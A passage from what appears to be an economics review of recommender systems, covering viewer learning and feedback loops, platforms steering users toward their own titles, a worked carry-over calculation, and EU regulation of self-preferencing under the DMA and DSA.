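| Different titles played | +1.2% |
| Share of sessions' first plays that came from recommendations | +0.5% |

Their explanation is that the platform has less data on less popular titles. In their model, the recommender scores a title by its general popularity plus a weighted signal of how well it suits the viewer:

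weight = *ασ*² / (1 + *ασ*²)

Here *σ*² measures how much tastes vary, and *α* is the precision of the signal, which rises with the quality of the technology and the amount of data on the title. Suppose *σ*² is 1, and *α* is 0.1 for a long-tail title, 1 for a middle-tail title and 10 for a superstar. If better technology doubles every *α*, the weight rises from 0.09 to 0.17 for the long-tail title, from 0.50 to 0.67 for the middle-tail title, and from 0.91 to 0.95 for the superstar. The middle-tail title gains the most in this example, but a different group could gain the most if the technology were much worse or much better.

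In this model, only the platform is uncertain. Viewers know what every title is worth to them, so they have nothing to learn by watching.

People watched 1.3% more titles for at least 30 minutes, or to the end if shorter, but the fraction of titles they watched that long fell slightly, as did the fraction they rated positively. Aridor and colleagues suggest that better recommendations led people to try some titles they were less keen on. After accounting for this, the researchers could not tell whether the newly played titles were better or worse matches.

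The 0.21% increase in viewing days is about a twentieth of the 4% that the first study attributes to roughly ten years of progress. At a steady pace, 60 days of progress would have added only about 0.07%. Progress may have been unusually fast in early 2025, or the model may underestimate the effect of ten years of improvements.

The effects on viewing were stable or growing from week to week. Growth could mean that viewers were learning, but it could also have come from the recommender, which was improving throughout the experiment. Giving both groups the same recommender afterwards, as Google did with its advertisements, would have helped show whether viewers had changed.

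### Learning, habit or taste?

The Netflix choice model doesn't separate learning, habit and lasting taste, because all three appear in it as effects of viewing history. Zielnicki and colleagues say they were more interested in modelling how preferences change than in distinguishing the effect of past choices from lasting differences in taste.

The cause matters for predicting viewing after a different recommender changes what people watch, though it may not matter for predicting tomorrow's viewing under the current one. Suppose a new recommender gets someone to watch a bad thriller. If she acts out of habit, she will watch more thrillers. If her tastes are fixed, her later choices won't change. If she learns from what she watches, she will probably expect less of other thrillers. Her viewing history records that she watched the thriller, but not how much she liked it.

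*Consumer Learning, Switching Costs, and Heterogeneity* (Osborne, 2007) used households' purchases of laundry detergent to separate the effect of having ever tried a new detergent, which reflects learning, from the effect of having bought it last time, which reflects the cost of switching. A version of the model without learning overpredicted how much an introductory discount would raise later sales, because some people who try a detergent find they dislike it. A version without switching costs underpredicted the increase.

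Like an introductory discount, a recommendation gets people to try something. A model that treats all dependence on past viewing as habit could therefore overestimate how much a recommendation affects later viewing. But people buy detergent repeatedly and usually watch a film once, so the size of the error may be quite different for films.

Learning isn't always the right explanation either. Dubé, Hitsch and Rossi (2010), in *State dependence and alternative explanations for consumer inertia*, found that grocery purchases were consistent with brand loyalty but not with search or learning. Moshkin and Shachar (2002), in *The Asymmetric Information Model of State Dependence*, propose a way to distinguish loyalty from missing information. Suppose two products become more attractive by the same amount. In the usual loyalty model, a person's chance of repeating her previous choice stays the same,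 because the gap between the products hasn't changed. If she has to decide whether to find out about the other product, her chance of repeating the choice can change.

Viewing history is therefore a poor substitute for measured beliefs. Two people with identical Netflix histories may have very different expectations of *The Equalizer* because one has read the reviews or seen similar films elsewhere. Asking them what they expect, as the MovieLens researchers did, would reveal the difference.

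### What would change after the switch

The simulated replacement changes what appears on the home page. As Zielnicki and colleagues describe the procedure, it doesn't simulate the new viewing histories that would follow, so it best represents the period just after a switch, when viewers still have everything they learned under the current recommender.

Over time, viewers would learn less about their own tastes from worse recommendations. *How do you know you won't like it if you've (never) tried* (2026) presents a model in which a provider decides what a consumer gets to try, and too little variety can leave her with mistaken beliefs about what she likes. Viewers who see only popular titles might never discover less popular ones they would enjoy. Weaker viewing habits would also reduce engagement, so the long-run losses could exceed 4% and 12%.

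On the other hand, people might learn to search for themselves, or become surer about popular titles and watch them more readily, which would reduce the loss of engagement. But greater familiarity with popular titles and less experience of the rest would both concentrate viewing, so the popularity ranking might raise the HHI by more than 42.5%.

The estimated bonus reflects how people respond to recommendations from the current system, which they have reason to trust. Zielnicki and colleagues consider their estimates of the losses to be lower bounds because people would probably trust a worse system less. This is a reasonable inference about trust, but it doesn't account for the replacement being untuned or for viewers getting better at finding titles themselves.

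The simulation also leaves out retraining. Matrix factorisation benefits from training on viewing data that the current recommender helped produce, including data on moderately popular titles that matrix factorisation might rarely have recommended. An old recommender can benefit from a new one in the same way during an A/B test. After a real switch, matrix factorisation would increasingly train on data it had influenced, which would probably make the loss larger than 4% and could concentrate viewing further. It might improve in one respect, because the new data would include which of its own recommendations people ignored.

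The 16% estimate for random recommendations avoids the retraining problem, since choosing titles at random requires no training. But viewers would probably lose trust fastest in a home page of random titles, so changes in trust may affect this estimate more than the others.

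## Firms that profit from shaping what customers try

Zielnicki and colleagues simulated three replacements for Netflix's recommender, none of which took into account how much the company earns from each title. A real platform may earn more from its own films, or from sellers who pay a higher commission, which gives it a reason to steer consumers toward them. Steering affects what people learn by consuming, as well as how much rivals invest and charge.

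### Do platforms steer?

*Artificial intelligence recommendations* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2024) reviews several studies that give good evidence that platforms can steer what customers try. Aguiar and Waldfogel found that people listened to a song more because Spotify had added it to a popular playlist. They compared songs that were added with songs that barely missed, so the result doesn't show that Spotify could turn any song into a hit. Farronato and colleagues used a browser extension to record what Amazon shoppers saw and bought, and found that shoppers seldom looked past the first couple of results. When the researchers replaced some products with others from further down the list, the promoted products sold at least as well as the removed ones would have.

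Zhang and Ferreira used an experiment in which a video-on-demand company randomised the prices and positions of films. Viewers were less sensitive to price when a film was in a prominent slot, so a company that ranks films for profit has a reason to put expensive ones there.

Evidence that platforms use this power for profit is thinner. Aridor (2022), in *The Social Network Mixtape*, notes that Pandora said in court that it adjusts recommendations according to who owns a recording. The thesis also cites a report that Netflix recommended *House of Cards* on its release to people regardless of what they had watched before. Pandora's statement is better evidence because it comes from the company. Netflix had no viewing data on its new series, so it may have had to recommend it widely to learn who liked it.

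Calvano and colleagues also describe Amazon's practice of placing its own brands at the top of search results. Position alone doesn't prove steering, since a cheap own-brand battery may be what most shoppers want. To prove steering, researchers would have to show that Amazon ranks its own brands above equally suitable products from other sellers.

### What a biased recommendation still tells viewers

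Viewers who know that a platform favours its own films can discount its recommendations. In *Recommenders' Originals*, Aridor and Gonçalves (2022) work out how far a platform can favour its own films before viewers ignore its recommendations. The version of the model in Aridor's thesis shows how this works.

A streaming platform offers one film of its own and one from an independent studio. Each film is either good or bad, and a company that invests more is more likely to make a good one. Viewers know these chances, the platform's motive and its recommendation rule, but not whether each film is good. The platform and the studio split the subscription revenue according to how much people watch each film.

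Suppose the studio's film has a 60% chance of being good and the platform's has a 30% chance.

| How the films turn out | Chance | Unbiased platform recommends | Profit-seeking platform recommends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both good | 18% | Either, at random | Its own |
| Only the platform's is good | 12% | Its own | Its own |
| Only the studio's is good | 42% | The studio's | Its own two times in seven |
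| Both bad | 28% | Either, at random | Its own |

If *p* is the platform's chance of making a good film and *s* is the studio's, the fraction in the third row is:

chance of recommending its own film when only the studio's is good = *p*(1 − *s*) / ((1 − *p*)*s*)

Overall, the platform recommends its own film 70% of the time. When it does, viewers can work out that each film has a 43% chance of being good, so they have no reason to ignore the recommendation. If the platform recommended its own film any more often, they would watch the studio's film instead. When the platform recommends the studio's film, viewers can be certain that the studio's film is good and the platform's is bad.

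Unbiased recommendations would get viewers a good film 72% of the time. The profit-seeking platform gets them one 60% of the time, the same as if they had no advice and always chose the studio's film. Viewers who discount the recommendations therefore do no worse than they would without them, but the platform keeps the whole benefit of its information. If the platform's own film is at least as likely to be good as the studio's, the platform recommends its own every time, and viewers learn nothing from the recommendation.

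Peitz and Sobolev (2022), in *Inflated Recommendations*, find a similar limit for a firm that sells one product to people with different tastes. Suppose flexible customers value the product at 6, while picky customers are equally likely to value it at 10, if it suits them, or 0, if it doesn't. The firm can recommend it to every picky customer it suits and to two thirds of those it doesn't. A picky customer who gets a recommendation then expects a value of 6, so the firm can sell to these customers and the flexible ones at that price. In the published version, the most profitable amount of inflation is the amount that makes picky customers who get a recommendation value the product exactly as much as flexible customers do.

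Peitz and Sobolev find that banning inflated recommendations can backfire, and the example shows one way this could happen. With 80 picky customers and 20 flexible ones, an honest firm with no production costs earns 360 by charging 6 and 400 by charging 10. So it charges 10, and the flexible customers go without a product they would have valued.

In both models, people understand the firm's motive and respond only to the information in its recommendations. The Amazon experiment suggests that prominence can sell products even when shoppers don't reason this way. If shoppers buy whatever is near the top because they don't look further, their scepticism does little to limit steering.

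### How rivals respond, and what the remedies do

The studio in the streaming model decides how much to invest, knowing that the platform will favour its own film. The studio's decision depends on how much it can earn elsewhere, such as in cinemas.

In the thesis version, a film that is certain to be good costs 1 to make, and one with a chance *q* of being good costs *q*². Suppose the platform would collect 0.5 in subscriptions if viewers were certain to get a good film, and proportionally less otherwise. Solving the model for three levels of outside revenue gives these chances that a viewer gets a good film:

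| What a surely good film would earn the studio elsewhere | Platform makes no films | Platform makes films and steers | Platform makes films but can't steer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 30% | 25% | 30% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 40% | 52% |
| 1.2 | 85% | 96% | 92% |

In the first row, the studio depends heavily on the platform. When the platform starts making films, the studio's chance of making a good one falls from 30% to 5%, because competing for viewers is no longer worthwhile. The platform invests enough to have a 25% chance of making a good film, and it recommends only its own film. Economists call shutting a rival out of the market in this way *foreclosure*.

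In the last row, cinema revenue already gives the studio a reason to make a good film. Because of the bias, the studio's share of viewing is only the difference between its chance of making a good film and the platform's. Each percentage point the studio adds to its chance therefore raises its share by a full percentage point, and it invests *more* than it would without a competitor.

Unbiased recommendations inform viewers better but halve that reward, because the studio then gets half the viewing even when the two films are equally likely to be good. In the first two rows, viewers gain from better information and from the studio's higher investment. In the last row, the studio and the platform both invest less, and viewers are worse off.

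In all three rows, the studio earns more and the platform less if the platform can't steer viewers. The studio would earn even more if the platform made no films, but viewers would be no better off than with unbiased recommendations. Making the platform sell its film business has the same effect in the model as making it recommend neutrally, because either way there are two producers and a neutral recommender.

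In the published article, Aridor and Gonçalves conclude that these remedies help consumers if the platform's potential revenue is large enough, but can harm them significantly otherwise. The thesis version finds that a ban on steering can also harm viewers when the platform is very large. Such a platform may invest heavily to shut out its rival, and it invests less if the ban prevents this. Both versions support targeting large platforms over small ones, but their differences leave some doubt about the very largest.

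Other theory is less favourable to small platforms. *Recommender systems and competitive harm* (Pires, 2025) summarises work by the economist Massimo Motta in which a platform that favours its own goods can reduce total welfare even when sellers could manage without the platform, because consumers miss better or cheaper alternatives.

### Keeping subscribers

The streaming model leaves out one reason for a platform to recommend well. People subscribe before the platform chooses its recommendation rule, so it can't attract them by promising honest recommendations.

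If the platform could first commit to a recommendation rule, it could charge more for better recommendations, but it would still keep only the share of revenue that matches its share of viewing. The wish to attract subscribers would then reduce steering but not end it. With the 60% and 30% films, the most profitable rule would recommend the platform's own film one time in six when only the studio's was good, instead of two times in seven. Viewers would get a good film 65% of the time, up from 60% but below the 72% possible without steering.

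A platform can also build a reputation for reliable advice, which Calvano and Jullien modelled in earlier work. Such a reputation depends on subscribers noticing bad advice. They notice a dull film, but they may never find out about a better one that the platform didn't show them.

### Concentration and prices

A recommender can concentrate a market even if nobody intends it to. Calvano and colleagues simulated shoppers who either looked through products in random order, with a search cost for each, or first received one personalized recommendation. The recommender used ratings for about 1.2% of possible user-product pairs.

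Calzolari, Calvano and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence Algorithmic Recommendation and Competition*, report that recommendations raised the HHI by 100% to 215%, depending on how much shoppers' tastes differed. They attribute this mainly to errors in the software's estimates, which favoured products with central characteristics over niche ones. Training on ratings that the recommendations had influenced made only a small difference. In the simulation by Chaney and colleagues, by contrast, the effects of retraining kept growing. This may be because Calvano and colleagues stopped collecting ratings once they had reached the 1.2%, so the loop had little time to build up.

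At fixed prices, consumers gained between 1.2% and 5.8% from better matches and less searching. When sellers could respond, they raised prices by 7% to 15% on average, which took away most or sometimes all of the gain. Calvano (2026), in *AI, Algorithmic Recommendations and Competition*, still expects consumers to gain under reasonable assumptions, although giving the software more data could reverse this. Making the platform recommend the same products to everyone lowered prices but worsened matches so much that consumers lost overall.

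The researchers also let the platform steer consumers by recommending a favoured product to some of those whom another product would have suited slightly better. The favoured seller cut its price to keep the steered customers, and its rivals cut theirs in response. These price cuts limited the profit from steering, so the platform did best by steering at most 32% of the consumers in that group. Consumers were worse off despite the lower prices, so a regulator who checked only prices could mistake harmful steering for healthy competition.

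Measures of market concentration can also miss a platform's favouritism. Castellini, Fletcher and colleagues (2023), in *Supplier competition on subscription-based platforms in the presence of recommender systems*, found that a platform that favours certain products doesn't concentrate the market any further, but does ensure that those products win.

### Learning from goods tried together

The simulated shoppers know their own tastes and only have to learn about the products. *How do you know you won't like it if you've (never) tried*, by Della Lena, Muscillo and Pin, studies a customer who has to infer her tastes from whatever a firm gives her to try.

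Suppose a restaurant sells curry and dumplings, separately or as a set meal. Her enjoyment of a meal is:

enjoyment = α + *x*₁β₁ + *x*₂β₂ + noise

Here *x*₁ and *x*₂ are the portions of curry and dumplings, β₁ and β₂ are how much she likes each, and α is a baseline she already knows. She estimates her tastes by least squares, choosing the values that best fit all the meals she has eaten:

estimated tastes = (*X*ᵀ*X*)⁻¹*X*ᵀ(*u* − α)

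variance of the estimates = σ²(*X*ᵀ*X*)⁻¹

The table *X* has one row for each meal, *u* lists how much she enjoyed each one, and σ² is the variance of the noise. The formula for the variance of her estimate doesn't include *u*, so how precisely she can know her tastes depends only on what she has eaten and how noisy her experience is.

Suppose she has had the set meal twice and the curry alone once, so the rows of *X* are (1,1), (1,1) and (1,0). The table shows the variance of her estimates in units of σ².

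| Next meal | Curry | Dumplings | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 1.50 | 2.50 |
| Another set meal | 1.00 | 1.33 | 2.33 |
| Curry alone | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.50 |
| Dumplings alone | 0.60 | 0.60 | 1.20 |

She learns little from another set meal because it mostly shows the combined value of the two dishes, which she already knows fairly well. After *n* set meals and one curry, the total variance is 2 + 1/*n*. One plate of dumplings would reduce the variance more than even a hundred set meals, which would leave it at 2.01.

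Learning about one dish also changes her estimate of the other. If she orders dumplings alone and enjoys them 1 unit more than she expected, her estimate for dumplings rises by 0.6 and her estimate for curry falls by 0.4, because she now thinks she gave the curry too much credit for the set meals. In the earlier film and restaurant models, a pleasant surprise made people expect more of similar goods, but here it makes her expect less of a good she has tried in the same meal, whether or not the two are similar.

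### Slowing or stopping what a customer learns

A firm can slow a customer's learning even if it knows only what she has consumed. Of all bundles of a given size, the one she learns least from follows the main pattern in her past consumption. In this example it would be about five parts curry to four parts dumplings, which is close to the set meal. The eigenvector of *X*ᵀ*X* with the largest eigenvalue gives the proportions. Della Lena and colleagues call such a bundle *popularity-biased*, and show that a firm can keep slowing her learning by offering it repeatedly. The eigenvector with the smallest eigenvalue gives the bundle that speeds up learning most. Here that bundle would combine dumplings with a negative amount of curry, so the closest dish a restaurant can serve is dumplings alone.

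The paper compares popularity-biased bundles to Netflix's "Top 10" lists. The comparison is loose, because the lists show what is popular overall, while the result concerns what one customer has consumed before. For someone who usually watches obscure documentaries, a list of hits might be quite informative.

A firm that also knows her true tastes and her current estimates can stop her from correcting her mistakes. If she overrates the curry by 2 and underrates the dumplings by 2, the set meal will on average be exactly as good as she expects, so she has no reason to revise either estimate. If the firm adds slightly more of the dish she underrates, the meal is better than she expects, and in some cases she partly credits the dish she already overrates. The firm would be misleading its customers deliberately, whereas an unrepresentative recommendation could mislead camera shoppers by accident.

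### When a mistake is worth keeping

Whether a firm wants its customers to stay mistaken depends on which mistake they are making. In the model, the firm charges whatever the customer thinks a good is worth. Suppose each dish costs nothing to make and the restaurant can sell the customer only one.

| | First customer | Second customer |
|---|---|---|
| Curry: what she thinks it is worth, and its true worth | 9 and 5 | 6 and 5 |
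| Dumplings: what she thinks they are worth, and their true worth | 4 and 7 | 4 and 7 |
| What the restaurant sells her | Curry for 9 | Curry for 6 |
| Effect of her mistake on profit | +2 | −1 |
| Effect of her mistake on her own welfare | −4 | −1 |
| Total effect | −2 | −2 |

If either customer knew her tastes, the restaurant would sell her dumplings for 7. Instead she eats a dish worth 5 to her, so the total loss is 2 in both cases. Any amount she overpays is a transfer to the restaurant and doesn't add to the total loss.

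The restaurant gains from the first customer's mistake, so it wants to preserve her belief about the curry. It loses from the second customer's mistake and would do better to give her dumplings to try, perhaps at a low price, so that she discovers how good they are. Della Lena and colleagues prove that the firm does this when future profits matter enough and each experience is informative enough. Steering customers for profit can therefore help them find goods they like. A firm that knows neither a customer's tastes nor her estimates slows her learning if it expects her to be disappointed, and speeds it up if it expects her to be pleasantly surprised.

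The model is a theory of what firms could do. Its one application to data covers 680 films, treating each film as a bundle of actors and its box office earnings as a measure of enjoyment. The authors present this only as an illustration. A streaming service also can't charge each viewer what she thinks a film is worth. It gains from a viewer's mistake only if the mistake keeps her subscribed or moves her viewing towards titles that cost the service less.

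The customer in the model also takes whatever the firm offers, whereas a real customer could order the dumplings herself, though she may not want to. After her first three meals, the variance of her estimate is 0.5 for the set meal, 1 for the curry and 1.5 for the dumplings, so she is surest about the set meal, which is also the one she would learn least from. If she dislikes uncertainty, as the MovieLens users studied by Aridor and colleagues apparently did, she may keep ordering the set meal after the restaurant stops promoting it.

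## A calculation: removing a boost for a platform's own titles

The effects of a boost can last after it is removed, partly because a customer may keep ordering the set meal after the promotion ends, and partly because a recommender may retrain on her orders. The following example combines both effects in one calculation. Its numbers are invented, so the results aren't estimates for any real platform.

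A streaming platform releases two titles each month, one of its own and one from a rival studio, and every viewer watches exactly one of them. In an ordinary month, the platform picks 30% of viewers at random and shows each of them only the title it recommends. The other 70% see both titles and choose for themselves.

The platform plans to boost its own title for one month, for example by showing 60% of viewers only that title. If the other 40% split evenly, its title gets 80% of the viewing. If a regulator blocks the plan, the title gets 50%, as it did the month before. Either way, there is no boost in later months. A static evaluation would put the effect of removing the boost at 30 percentage points, or 30 viewings for every 100 viewers.

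### What a viewer remembers

Viewers learn as in the film simulation by Aridor and colleagues, except that they learn only from the last title they watched. Before learning anything, a viewer expects each title to have a value of 0, with a variance of 1. The last title's value has a correlation of 0.5 with the value of the same producer's next title and 0 with that of the other producer's.

Suppose she last watched one of the platform's titles and it was worth *y* to her. With a risk aversion of 1, her certainty equivalents (the guaranteed values she would accept instead) are:

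platform's next title = 0.5*y* − ½ × 0.75 = 0.5*y* − 0.375

rival's next title = 0 − ½ × 1 = −0.5

She returns to the platform's titles if *y* is above −0.25, which happens 60% of the time when values are normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. She returns even after a slightly disappointing title because she is more certain what the next one will be like.

For a risk aversion of γ and a correlation of ρ, the threshold is −½γρ. A risk-neutral viewer returns if the last title was worth more than 0, which is 50% of the time. A viewer who likes uncertainty as strongly as the first viewer dislikes it returns only if the last title was worth more than 0.25, which is 40% of the time. The risk-neutral viewers learn as much as the others, but as many of them leave as return, so their learning has no effect on the platform's overall share.

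### Following 100 viewers

If the boost goes ahead, 80 of 100 risk-averse viewers watch the platform's title. The next month goes as follows:

1. The platform retrains on last month's viewing and recommends titles in the same proportions. Of the 30 viewers who see only one title, 24 see the platform's.
2. Of the 70 who choose for themselves, 56 last watched the platform's title and 14 the rival's. About 34 of the 56 return, and about 6 of the 14 switch to the platform.
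3. In total, about 63 people watch the platform's title, compared with 50 if there had been no boost.

So 13.1 of the original 30 points remain. The *carry-over*, the part of a change in one period that reappears in the next, is 13.1/30, or 0.438. Retraining contributes 0.30, because 30% of viewers watch whatever the platform recommends. The other 70% choose for themselves, and having last watched the platform's title raises their chance of choosing it again from 40.1% to 59.9%. Beliefs therefore contribute 0.7 × 0.197, or 0.138.

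If the carry-over stays the same every month, the effects form a geometric series:

cumulative effect = immediate effect × (1 + *c* + *c*² + …) = immediate effect / (1 − *c*)

Here *c* is the carry-over. The table shows how many points the platform's title loses when the boost is removed.

| Loops included | Carry-over | First month | Second month | Third month | All months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
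| None (static evaluation) | 0 | 30 | 0 | 0 | 30 |
| Beliefs | 0.138 | 30 | 4.1 | 0.6 | 34.8 |
| Retraining | 0.300 | 30 | 9.0 | 2.7 | 42.9 |
| Both | 0.438 | 30 | 13.1 | 5.8 | 53.4 |
| Both, if viewers like uncertainty | 0.162 | 30 | 4.9 | 0.8 | 35.8 |

Together, the two loops add 23.4 points, which is 5.7 more than the sum of their separate effects (4.8 from beliefs and 12.9 from retraining). The extra 5.7 points come from chains that pass through both loops. For example, the retrained recommender shows someone the platform's title, she learns from it and picks the platform's next title herself, and her choice goes into the data for the next round of training.

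When viewers like uncertainty, the belief loop works against the retraining loop and cuts the total from 42.9 to 35.8. An evaluator who allowed for retraining but ignored beliefs would overestimate the effect. Without retraining, the total would be 26.4, so even the static figure would be too high.

A regulator is more likely to end a long-running boost than to prevent a new one. Suppose viewers are risk-averse, and a boost that adds 16.9 points every month has run long enough for the platform's share to settle at 80%. After a permanent ban, the share falls to 63% in the first month, 56% in the second and 53% in the third, eventually reaching 50%. Only about 17 points of the 30-point drop occur in the first month. A company could truthfully report the first month's drop and leave the impression that the boost had little more than half its actual effect.

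### How far to trust the numbers

The 30% is arbitrary, and real viewers can search for a title or watch nothing. The belief carry-over may also be too high. In an earlier rough calculation from the MovieLens estimates by Aridor and colleagues, every 35 films that recommendations got an experienced viewer to watch led to one later film, as did every six for a newcomer. A belief carry-over of 1/35 would lower the combined total to about 44.7 points, barely more than retraining produces alone.

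The example also assumes that the platform's titles are as good as viewers expect. If they were worth 0.5 less on average, only 40% of the people who watched one would return. The same percentage switch to the platform after watching one of the rival's titles, so the belief carry-over would be zero.

Other simplifications probably make the loops look too short. The model draws each title's value independently, whereas under the original rule a viewer who returns because she liked the last title will tend to like the next one, and so return again. Viewers also remember only the last title, and the recommender uses only the last month's data.

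A constant carry-over is convenient but can be badly wrong. In the sleep-reminder experiment, late-night viewing was 13.8% higher in the campaign week and between 4.4% and 6.9% higher in each of the next six weeks. Someone who had measured only the first two weeks would have calculated a carry-over of at most 0.5 and used the formula to predict at most another 13.8 points across all the weeks after the campaign. The increases in those six weeks alone add up to at least 26 points. No single carry-over can reproduce this pattern, because the effect dropped quickly and then hardly faded.

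Finally, nobody else in the example reacts. The rival studio doesn't change its investment or prices, and viewers don't become suspicious of the recommendations.

### Europe's rule against self-preferencing

The European Union already bans some boosts of this kind. Its Digital Markets Act (DMA) applies only to *gatekeepers*, very large platforms that the European Commission has designated. Under Article 6(5), a gatekeeper may not rank its own services more favourably than similar services from other companies.

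On 23 July 2026, the Commission fined Google €460 million for breaking this rule on its search engine, according to the European Commission's *Commission fines Google €890 million for breaches of the Digital Markets Act* (2026). The rest of the €890 million total was for restrictions in Google's app store. The Commission calls the app store case "steering", but it uses the word to mean app developers directing customers to cheaper offers elsewhere.

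The European Commission's decision, *Case DMA.100193* (2026), covers services such as shopping, flights, trains, hotels, maps, translation, sports results and games. PPC Land's *Google faces cease and desist orders on nine services in EU search* explains that the Commission's test has three conditions: Google offers a distinct service within its search results, other companies offer similar services that also appear there, and Google treats its own more favourably. Favourable treatment includes showing a service more often, with more information or pictures, or with more ways for users to interact with it on the page.

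The test does not require evidence that the favouritism affected anyone. When Google objected that the Commission had no evidence of harm to users or rivals, the Commission answered that its assessment doesn't depend on effects, and that it has no duty to investigate them when judging how serious a breach is. Under Article 8(1), Google must show that its remedies are effective.

The feedback loops give some support to this approach, because if the effects of a boost arrive late and through several routes, a regulator that had to prove them before acting might wait for years. But a regulator can find that Google favoured its own hotel search without knowing how many people would otherwise have used a different site, or whether they would have found a better hotel.

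The Commission gave Google 60 days to comply, until about 21 September. On 8 September, Google introduced a new layout in Europe, which Stanciuc (2026) describes in *Google made EU search worse, and announced it*. One specialised search engine appears at the top, and two more follow with less detail. Below them is a carousel of hotels, airlines and restaurants, from which Google has removed real-time prices. A Google official called the change the biggest drop in quality in the search engine's 29 years. Stanciuc points out that all the figures behind that claim come from Google.

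Critics doubted that Google had gone far enough. *Google Self-Preferencing* (Januschewsky, 2026) reports a comparison by a campaign group, the Initiative for Neutral Search. On 26 September, a search for "things to do in Brussels" still showed Google's own travel advertisements at the top, as it had in August 2024. One search can't settle whether Google complied overall. The decision did not prescribe a layout, and CER's *Joint Industry Statement* (2026), issued on the day of the decision, said it was unresolved how compliance would work in practice. If the Commission finds that Google has not complied, it can impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover, but only through a further decision.

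Early traffic figures for the new layout will be hard to interpret. Someone who has compared hotels in Google's own box for years knows what to expect from it and may be unsure about a site she has never used. If she dislikes uncertainty, she will be slow to switch, and the first months will understate the long-run effect. Google's algorithm also still ranks the rivals. If it learned from clicks under the old layout, it may rank the already prominent sites first, and the top position will then bring them more clicks. Because Google removed real-time prices at the same time, comparing traffic before and after the change can't separate the effect of losing the boost from the effect of losing a useful feature.

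The European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings* describes another DMA order, a decision of 16 July 2026 on how Google must share anonymised search data with competing search engines, including chatbots that offer search. Google has appealed, according to Euronews' *Google appeals EU data-sharing order, warns of 'irreversible harm'* (2026). The order could help rivals train better recommenders, but people made many of the clicks in the data because of where Google had placed the results, so rivals that don't correct for this will partly learn to reproduce Google's rankings.

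The European Commission has also reviewed the DMA as a whole, and its *Review highlights Digital Markets Act remains fit for purpose* (April 2026) announced that the law had given businesses new opportunities and users more control. The Commission's review report gives the law's purpose as making digital markets contestable and fair. *The EU's Marking of Its Own Digital Markets Act Homework Found Wanting*, from AEI, an American think tank critical of the law, objects that the evidence came mainly from stakeholders' answers to a request for information and that the Commission seems to have overlooked quantitative research. This is a serious weakness for measuring feedback loops, because a hotel site can report that its traffic rose, but not what its traffic would have been without the law or what users have learned.

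### Switching a feed on and switching it off

Article 38 of the EU's Digital Services Act instead requires very large platforms and search engines to offer at least one version of each recommender that doesn't rely on profiling (using personal data to predict things such as a person's interests). The first platforms have had to do this since August 2023. Each year, platforms and search engines of this size must also assess the risks their recommenders create and pay for independent audits. An auditor can confirm that this version exists and works, but the option's effect depends on who uses it and on what they have already seen.

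An experiment on the social network X suggests that this history matters. X let users choose between an algorithmic feed and a chronological one, which showed only posts from accounts they followed. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (*Nature*, 2026), Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues randomly assigned American users to one of the two feeds for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023 and paid them to stay on it. About three quarters of the 4,965 people who finished had been using the algorithmic feed beforehand. The table compares people who had to switch feeds with people who started on the same feed and stayed on it.

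| Outcome | Effect of switching the algorithm on | Effect of switching it off |
|---|---|---|
| Prioritised issues such as immigration and crime | +4.7 points | +0.9 points |
| Considered the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 points | −1.0 points |
| Did not have a positive view of Ukraine's president | +7.4 points | −0.8 points |
| Followed at least one conservative account | +3.7 points | +0.2 points |

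None of the effects in the last column is distinguishable from zero. The sample for switching off was about three times as large, so a lack of data doesn't explain the difference. On an index of all the questions about policy and current events, switching on moved people 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction, and switching off moved them 0.02 in the same direction. The second estimate is precise enough to rule out a reversal as large as the first effect. Neither change affected which party people identified with or how hostile they felt towards the other party.

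Gauthier and colleagues think the accounts people followed explain part of the asymmetry. The algorithm showed more posts by conservative activists, and some people who had switched it on began following them. As a result, these people's *chronological* feeds contained 60% more posts by conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had never switched. Switching the algorithm off again would not have removed those posts.

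This carry-over is stored in the platform's list of people the user follows. Retraining the recommender wouldn't clear it, and neither would a change in what the user expects to enjoy, unless she also unfollowed people.

Another possible explanation is that people had chosen their original feeds, and those who had actively selected the chronological one may react differently to an algorithm. The results held up when the researchers weighted the two groups to match in age, education and other characteristics, but they acknowledge that unmeasured traits could still matter. The study also concerns political opinions on one platform, not beliefs about the match value of a film.

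Even so, the experiment is a reason for caution about tests that only switch a policy off. An earlier study of Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 US election replaced the algorithmic feed with a chronological one and found no detectable effect on political attitudes. That result applies to people who had already used the algorithm, perhaps for years, and can't show what it does to a newcomer. In the two-title example, introducing a boost and removing it have equal and opposite effects because the carry-over is the same in both directions, but this symmetry apparently did not hold on X. To find out what feeds without profiling do, a regulator would need to randomise the default for new accounts as well as existing ones.

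### What an evaluator should measure

To find the effect of removing a boost or changing a feed, an evaluator should measure:

1. **The immediate change in consumption**, including what people chose instead and whether they consumed less overall.
2. **The same outcomes over several later periods.** Two periods give a first estimate of the carry-over, and more are needed to see whether it is constant.
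3. **Expectations and uncertainty**, before and after, for the promoted goods, for similar goods and for unrelated ones. A change confined to similar goods points to informational spillovers.
4. **Whether people seek or avoid uncertainty** in this market, since this can reverse the sign of the belief loop.
5. **How good the promoted goods turned out to be** compared with what people expected.
6. **What the platform showed each person**, in which position and with what probability, and how much consumption came from recommendations.
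7. **The carry-over with the training data frozen.** In the two-title example, the second month's effect would fall from 13.1 points to 4.1, and the difference is the part that retraining causes.
8. **Follows, subscriptions, watchlists and default settings**, which can preserve an effect after both the policy and the recommender have changed.
9. **Results for new and established users separately**, and for switching the policy on and off separately.
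10. **Whether people are better off**, judged by how much they liked what they chose, what they paid and how long they searched. Market shares alone can't show this.

Platforms hold most of the data for items 1, 2, 6 and 8, and only they can freeze the training data. The Commission could ask for these measurements when a gatekeeper has to show that its remedy works. Outsiders can collect some of the rest. Gauthier and colleagues worked without X's cooperation, using two surveys, public lists of followed accounts, and a browser extension that recorded the first 100 posts in each feed. But they had to rely mostly on participants' reports that they had stayed on the assigned feed, and only 599 people ran the extension at the end.
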